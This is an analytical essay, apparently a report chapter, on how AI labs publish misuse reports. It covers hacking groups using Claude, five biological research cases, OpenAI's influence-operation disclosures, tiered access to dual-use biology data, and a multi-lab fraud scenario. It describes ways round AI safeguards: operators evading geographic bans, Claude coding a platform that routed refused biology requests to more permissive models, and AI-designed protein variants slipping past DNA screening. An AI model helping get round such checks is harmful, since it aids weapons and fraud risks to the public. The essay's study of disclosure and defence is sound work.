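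| Possible cause | What Anthropic should find if the cause was important |
|---|---|
| The November report | Little use of the method before 13 November, a jump soon afterwards, and attackers who paste in the report, mention it or copy its particular division of labour |
| Free frameworks | The frameworks' standard files and instructions in attackers' sessions, with more use after new versions come out |
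| More capable models | The same attackers succeeding more often after a model release without changing their methods |
| Better detection | Just as many cases before November when investigators search old logs with the new tools |

The clearest sign that publication helped spread a method would be attackers mentioning the report to Claude, but many could read it and never mention it. Others would try the method on a rival's model or a downloaded one. It would be useful to compare how quickly the method spread with the spread of a similar one that a developer had discovered and kept secret. If the secret method spread as quickly, publication probably made little difference.

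The November report was probably a minor cause, since two of the six groups used public frameworks and there is no evidence that any of the six used Anthropic's description. But Anthropic hasn't said whether it looked for such evidence, so its absence is only weak reassurance. The September report carries more risk of this kind because it describes the workflows in much greater detail. For example, it sets out the stages of GTG-10007's search for flaws in network equipment, from loading the equipment's software to testing a finished exploit. Other AI companies can use that sequence to recognise similar customers, but the equipment makers and the general public need to know little more than that such searches now run day and night.

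### How notable cases mislead

Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical, but readers can still easily underestimate the effect of choosing notable ones. A developer might ban 1,000 accounts for hacking, with AI running most of the attack in only ten of them. If the developer writes up five of those ten because they are alarming, and five of the other 990 because they are interesting for other reasons, AI will have run most of the attack in half of the published cases but in only 1% of all the cases.

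The real figures suggest such a gap. In most of the September operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. In the 832-account study, only 6.5% of accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network, and fewer than 12 used it to operate other computers through remote-access services. These figures aren't directly comparable with the September description, and part of the difference may reflect real change since the study ended in March. Still, someone who read only the September report would form a very different picture of the average hacker than the study gives.

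Success also makes a case more notable. One hacktivist used AI to get inside 14 organisations, which shows that a single person can now do this. But we don't know how many hacktivists tried something similar and failed, so we can't estimate from this case how likely the next one is to succeed. Anthropic overstated its evidence when it wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because its cases support that claim only for some attacks.

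Journalists tend to give the caveat too little weight. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in full, but its headline presents a few exceptional cases as the general rule. The article also says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, although Anthropic's count included organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. It attributes the Chinese operation to two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic said that two of the operators were undergraduates. Each change makes the attackers look either more successful or more amateurish than Anthropic reported.

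Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, noted that readers can learn only a limited amount from a developer's own reporting. Anthropic could have solved much of this problem at almost no risk by giving the number of accounts banned for hacking over the same months and explaining how it picked the six groups. It also had a risk scale already, on which the average account in its sample scored 46.8 and GTG-1002 scored 100. Printing a score beside each September case would have shown readers how unusual these hackers were.

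## Biological cases published with details withheld

The September 2026 report that described six hacking groups also covers five cases in biology, but Anthropic withheld much more detail about these. It named no researcher, institution or country. All five cases concern scientists whose research could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. As far as the company knew, no other company had published evidence that its own product might have helped a biological weapons programme.

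### The five cases

Two of the cases involve gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Scientists do this partly to learn which natural changes in a virus they should watch for, but they may create a more dangerous virus.

| Research | How far Claude helped |
|---|---|
| A grant application for gain-of-function work on the chikungunya virus, planned at a military research institute | Safeguards blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit documents about the research |
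| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, mainly with planning and data analysis |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing new molecules from them, meant for painkillers and other drugs | Safeguards stopped little of the work |
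| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Safeguards stopped little of the work |

Much of the coverage said Anthropic had blocked the research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote of five blocked chats. That description fits the first grant application and partly fits the bird flu work, where the safeguards pushed the researcher onto weaker models. In the other three cases, Claude mostly did what the scientists asked. Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill on a large scale, so it let through work on new venoms and toxins.

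The uplift seems to have been small. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got limited help and concluded that the five cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but the scientist still has to get funding and carry out the experiments.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives readers some idea of how unusual the five cases are, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 35 it found concerning.

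### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic said it was withholding the institutions, countries, "the specific biological agents" and research techniques involved. The only reason it gave was fairness to the people concerned, who are working scientists and could be harmed if they or their laboratories were identified.

The second reason to withhold details is that some methods are dangerous to publish, whoever used them, for as long as the world lacks a defence. A technique for making a virus more harmful would be unsafe to print even if a court had convicted the scientist who used it. Fairness, the first reason, applies to names and anything from which a specialist could guess them, at least until someone has proved intent.

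Anthropic didn't fully keep its promise to withhold details. It named chikungunya, identified the bird flu as an H5 virus and said the third case involved orthopoxviruses. It may have meant only to withhold particular strains and alterations, but readers could easily take the promise more broadly. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the agents, then named chikungunya a few paragraphs later. Anthropic was more careful with the toxins, which it described only by type.

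Naming the viruses probably added little danger, because scientists have publicly debated bird flu research of this kind since 2011. The greater risk was to the researchers. A limited number of institutes work on any given virus, and the report also gives the type of institution and when Anthropic found the activity. Anthropic blocks Claude in only a few countries, and Gounder gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples. Someone who knows the field could use these details to list suspects and settle on the wrong laboratory, which would then have to defend itself even though the report never mentions it.

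### Scientists whose intent is unproven

Two outside experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

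Weber's description goes well beyond what Anthropic said it knew. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though gain-of-function work at a military institution concerned him.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases whether or how the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens in the report are current threats to public health, so scientists have good reasons to study them. The US military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz accepted that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a secret programme, but said it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said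 the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around geographic blocks to get the help their American and European colleagues already have.

On the published evidence, Koblentz has the better case. Anthropic mainly established that these users got around its controls on where people may use Claude, which was its stated reason for banning the accounts in the two toxin cases. Some details are more suspicious. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. But scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors.

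Anthropic reasonably argues that a scientist's honest intentions don't settle what a programme is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. But the same argument makes it nearly impossible for a scientist to remove the suspicion that a programme is for weapons, because the scientist could sincerely deny it whether or not it was true.

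Journalists often dropped the doubt about intent. Engadget and the Washington Examiner both treated intent as settled in their headlines, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* and *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. In the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described all of the roughly 35 research efforts as potentially concerning. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted the viruses to evade immune defences better, whereas Anthropic had said the application was explicitly about weakening the viruses.

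Withholding the names protected individuals from these mistakes, but Anthropic's wording made the mistakes more likely. It put the cases under the heading of biological misuse in a report about threat actors. Elsewhere in the report, it often stated medium or high confidence when it linked surveillance operations to governments, but it gave no confidence rating for whether any of the biological research served a weapons programme. Anthropic could have treated these cases more fairly, without revealing any biology, by stating a rating, even a low one, and giving the most plausible innocent explanation beside each case.

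### Claims that outsiders can't check

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quoted an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified". One user's reaction is weak evidence of how people received the report, but the complaint is correct. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld most of this to be fair to the scientists. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the suspicion or clear the scientists of it.

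The early readers solve only part of the problem. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but Volz doesn't say that they saw any of the conversations behind it.

Anthropic also had something to gain. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it published the report two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. The resignation can't explain a 154-page report, though it may have affected how people read it. More relevantly, Anthropic argues in the report for giving the strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users and keeping records of what they do, and its own products were already moving in that direction. But it also admits that Claude helped in several of the cases, which reflects badly on the company.

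Indicators can't show what an experiment was for. As with GTG-1002, a confidential outside review would be more useful. A small panel of biologists and weapons experts could see the names and conversations and publish only whether they agree with Anthropic's assessment.

### What publication added

The chikungunya case is the best test of whether bans and private warnings are enough. The request came through an online platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told the affected AI labs and government authorities.

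The platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform from ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through services that keep no record of conversations. The platform also sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said which other model received the requests or whether it answered them.

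Publication in September could not keep the operator out either, and the AI labs most affected already knew. It may have helped companies that Anthropic hadn't warned, such as smaller developers whose customers use similar platforms. Its main effect was on policy. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that no US policy required developers to check their models for such risks. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quote him as saying the public needs to know that the government is reviewing the most powerful models. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar used the report to argue that Congress should stop relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

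David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the report for replacing hypotheticals with evidence. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he wrote that the debate was no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. The hacking cases support his claim, but the biological cases are weaker evidence because, as Common Dreams noted, Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist with nefarious aims.

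Publishing the report also had a drawback, because any reader could learn from it roughly which kinds of biological research Anthropic's filter was not designed to stop, and that Anthropic's weaker models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could have shared that information privately with other AI labs.

The most useful facts for legislators were that bans lasted only days and that a commercial platform would switch to another company's model when Claude refused. Neither fact involves biology, so Anthropic could have published both without naming any viruses, and the policy argument would have lost very little.

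### Why biology differs from software

People set deadlines for publishing software flaws on the assumption that a patch is possible, but nobody can patch the human immune system. A vaccine for a new virus takes months at best and must then reach billions of people. Doctors have known about chikungunya for decades, but according to Anthropic it still has no licensed treatment.

Screening DNA orders is one of the few defences that work before anyone falls ill. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) judged this approach increasingly insufficient. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also sees a major gap in screening because US rules cover federally funded research but don't bind every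 provider. A presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise those rules, but in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still couldn't establish whether they had done so.

Because one success may be catastrophic, even a very unlikely one matters. Suppose that a published detail gives 20 capable people knowledge they would otherwise have lacked, and that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that kills five million people. The expected toll is:

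20 × 0.000001 × 5,000,000 = 100 deaths

On these invented numbers, publishing the detail would have to save more than 100 lives to be justified, even though there is a 99.998% chance that nobody would ever misuse it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a developer can't learn them from experience, because it could publish a hundred such details, see no harm and still have been reckless. Researchers could count attacks on decoy computers after a software flaw became public, but they can't run a similar study with pandemics.

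Nobody can recall biological details published by mistake, either. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about high-risk biological data on the open web. A leaked software exploit also stays online, but it loses most of its value when users install the patch.

The best argument against extreme caution is that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon. The Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing as remaining barriers. The Goldilocks zone is therefore limited to people who have a laboratory but lack one piece of knowledge, though that group may be growing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing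 one, but the trials suggest that inexperience is not a reliable defence.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virologists had to decide how much dangerous detail to publish long before AI companies did. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to Science and Nature on altered bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the results suggested bird flu might be able to start a human pandemic.

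In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had no power to order this. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

The board wanted the missing details to go to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no system existed for choosing those people. Countries where bird flu was circulating had a strong claim to the information, but sharing it more widely would make it harder to keep secret. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly, and it favoured publishing the full papers after a delay.

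On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself and backed publishing revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous viruses in nature. Fouchier's revision also made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

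The reversal doesn't prove that withholding was a mistake, as supporters of openness sometimes claim. The papers had changed, and six members still objected to one of them. Secrecy was also less useful by then, because Fouchier had discussed his results at a conference in September 2011 and many people had read the manuscripts. The clearer failure was that the board recommended giving the details only to selected readers before anyone had worked out who would select them.

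### A weakness in DNA screening

In October 2025 Science published a paper that had such a system from the start. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, described a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. The team, led from Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Screening software missed many of the variants because their sequences differed too much from the originals. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so they could only predict which variants would still work.

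The researchers began the project in October 2023. Before announcing the problem, they spent months working privately with DNA companies and the makers of the screening software, who developed and distributed improvements. The paper was therefore published after a repair, as in coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. The repair was only partial, because the updated software caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work and doesn't help at companies that don't screen their orders.

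The public version reports that the weakness existed and how much the repair helped. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based organisation that the Nuclear Threat Initiative set up, controls access to the sensitive data and code, which it sorts into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

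Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material when it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave money for the storage. Science's editors accepted these terms, although the journal normally expects authors to make their data available. In 2012, no one had settled who would decide, who would hold the data, or for how long.

### Where tiered access can fail

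Reviewers can check an applicant's employer much more easily than the applicant's intentions. Anthropic said that the researcher in its bird flu case worked in a credible institutional context, so that person might pass a simple credential check. The operator of the chikungunya platform obtained new identities within weeks. Reviewers could ask for a named supervisor or confirm the application with the institution, but that won't help if the institution can't be trusted.

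Approved readers can also leak the material. If each of 50 readers has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness or a break-in, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. Giving each reader only the details they need would lower that risk more than a stricter confidentiality agreement would.

Reviewers may be too strict as well. A virologist at a small university in a poor country may not have a referee the reviewers know, even if the disease is common there. Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. An IBBIS employee co-wrote the paper, and IBBIS distributes free screening software. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but a rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the research.

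Withheld material may not stay secret for long. The Microsoft team used public design tools, so a skilled reader who knows the weakness exists might reproduce part of the work. Tiered access gives defenders time and is most valuable if they use that time to finish the repair.

Some scientists want to extend the same approach to the data used to train biological AI models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that an international group of more than 100 researchers has endorsed preventing the misuse of such models. According to Axios, the proposal would govern a small set of risky data somewhat like health records and leave most biological data open.

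Anthropic's biological cases already had two levels of access, because AI labs and authorities received information that the public did not. The experts best placed to check the claims were apparently left with the public version. A fuller arrangement might look like this:

| Information | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| How the resale platforms worked and how soon the operator returned | Everyone |
| Which biological requests got past the safeguards | Other AI labs |
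| Types of redesigned toxin that screening might miss | Makers of DNA screening software |
| Names, institutions and full conversations | Authorities, if the evidence justifies it, and a small outside panel |

Anthropic shouldn't choose the panel alone, since its members would be checking Anthropic's judgement. An organisation such as IBBIS could appoint them and include someone whose job is to argue that the research was innocent. The scientists can't make that argument themselves, because they may not know they are in the report.

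## OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns

A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic withheld names in its biological cases to protect people who may be innocent, but a report on an influence operation is nearly useless without names. Exposing an operation undoes some of its harm, whereas a report on malware doesn't remove it from infected computers. Once readers know that Russian operatives run a certain think tank, they can discount everything it publishes, including articles that no investigator has seen.

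Social media companies can use such a report to look for related accounts, and editors can use it to check contributors they have never met. Copycats learn little from it, because governments and marketing firms have known for years how to run fake accounts and invent journalists. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they would nearly always have had the knowledge anyway. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better, but that their main difficulty is reaching people in a credible way.

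### How OpenAI rates reach

OpenAI gives most of its influence cases a rating from 1 to 6. Nimmo designed the scale in 2020, before he joined the company, so that researchers could compare operations quickly using evidence that anyone can check. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the categories:

| Category | How far the content spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | – |
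| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Fake news sites about Africa and the UK, run from Russia |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A supposed think tank in Israel, promoted from Russia |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by an apparently invented academic on African news sites |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A research centre in Latin America, run from Russia |
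| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | – |

The rating depends on the furthest point the content reached, so one newspaper article can raise the rating of an operation whose posts almost nobody saw. It doesn't measure persuasion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence only by comparing people's behaviour with what would probably have happened without the operation. View counts don't provide that comparison. A low rating is still informative, because posts can't persuade people who never saw them, but a high rating is less so, since people may see a post and ignore it.

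Reporting how many people a campaign reached also guards against needless alarm, because even thousands of fake accounts may have hardly any followers. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them online. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that the size of the audience depended on the account and not on the AI-written text.

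OpenAI has a reason to report low reach, since low reach makes ChatGPT look less harmful. In May 2024, OpenAI said in its first influence report that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it found. A rating of an operation's reach is easier to trust than a general claim like that, but only if OpenAI identifies enough of the posts for outsiders to look up the figures.

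### The Chinese operator

The longest case in the February 2026 report concerns a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

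Other reports that the user brought for editing described "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 operators in one province alone. According to these reports, the teams ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of downloadable Chinese models, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but it found AI-made cartoons from the Takaichi campaign that its own models don't appear to have produced. The refusal therefore seems to have inconvenienced the operators somewhat without stopping them. OpenAI learned of the campaign's launch only because the user came back for help with the reports.

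The progress report mentioned a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, many from accounts created in late October. Another of the user's reports described an unusually named website that published dissidents' personal details. The name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a long-running operation that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

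OpenAI published the hashtag, the website's address and screenshots of the posts, so others can repeat the searches. It mostly paraphrased the user's reports. Outsiders can therefore confirm that someone ran such a campaign, but they have to take OpenAI's word that a ChatGPT user described it.

Almost nobody saw the campaign. By late November, no video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views, and the most viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

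OpenAI gave this case no rating. That is reasonable for the harassment the user described, such as operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America, because a threat needs to reach only one person. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism of the scale, which suits operations that try to go viral but not those that work by building relationships. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, that anyone still measuring China's operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point". But the Takaichi campaign did seek a public audience, and OpenAI could have rated that part separately, probably as Category 2 based on the published figures.

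### The Russian research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to make campaign content.

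The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center recruited local people who did real research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. These recruits wrote much of what the center published, so a tool that detects AI text would not have flagged that work.

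The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, asking them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to mention Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet said one school had held such an event, and that a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

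OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, its first at that level, because a politician had responded. That rating is open to doubt, since OpenAI itself warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage confirms that the school held an event, but both Bot Mutiny and NPR attribute the claim about the fake email to the operators themselves. Even if they did send it, the politician may have wanted such a ban already. Other false claims from the operation clearly reached some people, since they spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

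OpenAI published the names of the centre and its invented director, and enough detail about the school hoax for reporters to find the coverage of it. It didn't say who was responsible, but it saw possible links to a group that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, added that Russia's foreign intelligence service now reportedly runs that network.

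Some coverage exaggerated the role of AI. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operations used ChatGPT to spread sophisticated propaganda "on a mass scale", but the Russians had used it mainly for office work.

### Publicity for the story and its authors

A report that debunks a false story also repeats it, and OpenAI's account of the Takaichi campaign almost certainly reached more people than the campaign did. To use invented numbers, suppose press coverage brings a false story to 100,000 new readers and 0.5% of them later remember it as true. That misleads 500 people. Suppose also that a fifth of the story's original readers believed it, and that the correction reaches a tenth of those believers and convinces half of the people it reaches. The correction would then convince 1% of the original readers, so the story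 would need 50,000 original readers for the correction to undo as many false beliefs as the repetition creates.

Developers should therefore base how much of a falsehood they repeat on how widely it has already spread. For a cartoon with 108 views, the theme and the hashtag are enough. The Peruvian hoax had already appeared in the press of two countries, so editors there needed to know exactly which story to correct. OpenAI showed some restraint in naming only one of the three Chinese dissidents targeted by a sexual smear, but it could have left out that name too.

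Publicity can also help operators impress the people who pay them. The Russian operators already exaggerated their achievements to their superior, and they might quote OpenAI's first Category 5 rating too. This matters more when propaganda is a business. OpenAI thought an Iranian campaign in the same report looked like the work of a commercial firm, and the user linked to Rybar had asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year.

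However, a detailed report can embarrass operators in front of their sponsors. A sponsor who learns that 99.7% of a unit's posts attracted little response, or that its staff claimed credit for other people's events, has reason to doubt the unit's next progress report. This effect is only plausible, because OpenAI offers no evidence of how sponsors react. It is still a reason to publish failures as precisely as successes and to explain exactly what a high rating is based on.

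### What gave the operators away

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. OpenAI published some of the language mistakes that pointed to Russian speakers. For example, one article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide such clues, so the list would have been useful to them.

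Publishing these slips probably did little harm. They were already on public pages, and a better translation tool would have removed them. Publishing them also let readers judge for themselves whether the writers were Russian speakers. Operators do adapt to well-known giveaways. In February, OpenAI described users who asked for text without em dashes because readers take them as a sign of AI writing, but anyone could have learned that without reading a misuse report.

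It is useful for operators to know that OpenAI can catch them through their office work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get Russian operators caught. An operator who reads this might move that work to a downloadable model, which OpenAI can't monitor.

There is mildly reassuring evidence that operators don't always learn this lesson. OpenAI described the Chinese user's progress reports in February 2026, but the Russians were still writing similar reports in ChatGPT months later. One of those reports covered the Lima emails, so it must date from May or later. At least one group therefore missed the warning or ignored it. OpenAI can't count the groups that heeded it, because they would have disappeared from its logs.

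### Naming people and states

OpenAI said that the research centre's employees in Latin America appeared to have acted in good faith. Naming the centre still links anyone who lists it on a CV to a Russian operation. OpenAI could hardly warn the public without naming the centre, so its statement about the employees' good faith is their main protection and should be as prominent as the accusation.

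OpenAI handled a harder case well in its August report. It found signs that a few real people in Israel might have represented the Burke Institute at conferences and in article submissions. It said it couldn't determine their relationship with the Russian users, and it didn't name them. It did name academics whose work or photographs the institute had misused, which helps to clear them. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never heard of the institute.

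OpenAI was too cautious about naming news outlets. The Iranian operation in the October report used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, none of which OpenAI named. NPR identified two of them, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, the same day. NBC News found at least 21 of the articles at Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down the author pages. Readers of the unidentified outlets still don't know they may have read Iranian propaganda. OpenAI could have contacted the editors first, then published the list and made clear that the operators had deceived them.

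A developer also chooses which countries to accuse. The 2026 cases described here all came from China, Russia or Iran. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's mission requires it to counter covert interference by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", which suggests that it looks hardest for operations by those governments. The report covers Chinese-linked posts against American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. Readers might conclude that opposition to data centres is largely foreign, although OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the posts to real audiences.

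The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI named Stoic, an Israeli company, in 2024 and included cases from Cambodia and the Philippines a year later. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so someone who writes in Russian while hiding their location may stand out more than a propagandist in a permitted country. If OpenAI published a count of all disrupted operations by country, including those without a case study, it would help readers tell whether it is choosing its cases selectively.

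### What exposed operations do next

Exposed operations often come back. Spamouflage was still active in late 2025, two years after Meta attributed it. In June 2025, OpenAI listed the Iranian operation STORM-2035 as a repeat offender. About a week after OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, Brandt found its website still online and publishing new material, though Meta had used information from OpenAI to act against related accounts.

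OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives the most detailed history. It covers a Russian operation that the company first exposed in October 2024. The operators returned with the same fake news sites but changed their methods. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, found that the operators' use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators turned to text and to videos with an AI-generated newsreader, using ChatGPT for scripts and other companies' tools for some of the footage. Their main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and their YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views.

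OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2. The change corrected an overestimate from 2024, so it isn't evidence that exposure made the operation shrink. The first rating relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites. Published details made it easier for others to find the mistake.

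Removing accounts without publicity doesn't reliably stop an operation either. According to the Chinese user, platforms took down almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. In November, well before OpenAI published anything about the campaign, other accounts were posting the same cartoons with the hashtag corrected.

These case histories can't be used to separate the effects of publicity from those of the accompanying bans. They also overrepresent operations that continued after exposure, because OpenAI would have no reason to include one that gave up in a later report. OpenAI can't easily tell whether such a group has disbanded or moved to another company's model. A fairer test would be to ban the accounts in every case, randomly choose which low-risk cases to publish at once and which to publish six months later, and compare how often the operators return during those six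 months.

Even operators who return are set back, because their new accounts start without followers. Follower counts seem to explain most of the difference between the Rybar tweet that got 150,000 views and the one that got 57.

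## Exchange between labs and reports to governments

Operators who lose their accounts at one AI company can move to another, and careful ones may use several companies from the start. Suppose a group of fraudsters looks for small-town councils that are paying for building work, poses as the builder, and asks each council to send its next payment to a new bank account. The group divides the work among the models of three companies, A, B and C.

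### One fraud and three models

| Company | What the group asks its model for | What the request looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A | A list of councils with building projects and the staff who approve payments | Sales research |
| B | Polite emails about invoices and a change of bank | Office correspondence |
| C | A website for a small building firm | Web design |

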